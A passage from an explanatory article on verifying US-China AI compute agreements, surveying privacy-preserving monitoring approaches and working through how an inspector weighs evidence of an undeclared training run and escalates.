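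Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party confirm what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks no one has yet proven that this can be achieved against a hostile state. He also assumes that both countries value the warning. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to join.

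Designers of privacy-preserving checks are more hopeful. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that cryptographic methods would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a practical version that combines recorders on network cables with random checks on isolated machines.

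These designs address the early steps of Daley's cycle better than the later ones. A single "pass" reveals almost nothing, but 200 sites that each report once a month produce 2,400 answers a year. Late or missing answers could show a rival when sites had outages. The two sides could combine each month's answers into one for all 200 sites, but then inspectors wouldn't know where to look after a "fail".

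Baker and colleagues suggest using AI systems as auditors that could investigate unexpected findings inside the sealed facility. The parties could erase the systems' memory afterwards. Once such systems are reliable enough, this would keep some of the better analysis that Daley fears inside the facility. The parties would also have to decide whether to publish the tests, which would make them easier for both sides to trust but also easier to evade.

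Even if no secrets leak, it is still hard to prove that no undeclared run took place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes an unequal burden of proof for negative claims like this one. Cryptography alone can't show that the data cover every chip.

Governments will also have to say which claims they want to prove. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by developers of verification tools, gives examples, such as that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can check several such claims and others only one, so a later change to the rules could require new equipment.

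*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares what it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking such claims. Its twelve authors, who include Chinese and American researchers, present the approaches as complementary and stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity. They expect that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

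Embedded evaluators and staff interviews would count as oversight, re-execution and cryptographic proofs as proof, and chip security features as infrastructure. Oversight could begin soonest, but the people doing it would see secrets. Proofs expose less but cover only the records they start from. Infrastructure could eventually give the most complete coverage, though both countries would have to trust the equipment. Because the three approaches have different weaknesses, combining them should help more than adding another method of the same kind.

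### A worked decision

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector has three results from one month at the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents:

- The compute balance leaves 2% of the work unexplained, or 2×10^24 FLOP.
- A power monitor detected what looks like training on chips that the operator reported as doing inference. The monitor catches 60% of hidden runs and has a 1% false alarm rate.
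- The declared training run passed re-execution, with all 300 sampled segments matching.

The inspector can conclude that the declared run is probably genuine. The clean result provides almost no evidence about the other chips, because a separate hidden run would not change it. It also can't offset the other two findings.

The inspector can weigh those findings by multiplying the odds of a hidden run. Suppose the chance of a hidden run was 1% before the tests, or odds of 1 to 99. If remainders this large occur at 80% of sites with hidden runs and 20% of honest sites, the compute balance multiplies the odds by 4. The power alarm multiplies them by 60. The odds become 240 to 99, a probability of 71%. But if a software update could have caused both findings, it would be safer to count only the power alarm.

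| Chance of a hidden run before the tests | After both findings, if independent | After the power alarm only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 6% |
| 1% | 71% | 38% |
| 10% | 96% | 87% |

Two governments could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether a violation is likely, because one trusted the other side less to begin with. The inspector should therefore publish the error rates and the assumptions as well as any final probability.

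None of this proves a violation, but the inspector can't wait long. A run using 2% of the site's work would pass 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity, from requests for clarification to partial penalties. In this case the inspector could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the operator to preserve the logs, recorded traffic and memory of the suspicious chips.
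2. Ask what happened on those chips, including any crashes, repeated work and software changes.
3. Re-execute samples of their recorded traffic, count the chips again and interview the staff on duty separately.
4. If doubts remain, request more detailed test results or permission for authorised people to examine the code.

Baker and colleagues treat a pause as an emergency measure because shutting down computing clusters is expensive. If the suspicious activity involves only 2,000 of the 100,000 chips, pausing those would cost little, and the inspector could reasonably request a pause at the start. The report then depends on what the investigation finds.

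| Result of the investigation | What the inspector can report |
|---|---|
| Records explain 1.5×10^24 FLOP as work repeated after crashes, and the sampled traffic matches the declared model | No evidence of a violation. The remaining 5×10^23 FLOP carries over to next month's balance |
| The chips ran an undeclared training job of 3×10^23 FLOP | A failure to declare. The job itself was below the limit |
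| The samples match no declared model, and the operator can't explain them | Strong evidence of undeclared work, possibly up to 2×10^24 FLOP |
| The operator refuses access | Compliance unconfirmed, and a breach if the treaty defines refusal as one |

Even strong evidence of undeclared work doesn't show who was responsible. A customer may have deceived the cloud company, or the company may have acted on government orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report would count against them. The inspector's report should state who knew what and when, as far as the evidence allows, and let the governments choose the penalty.
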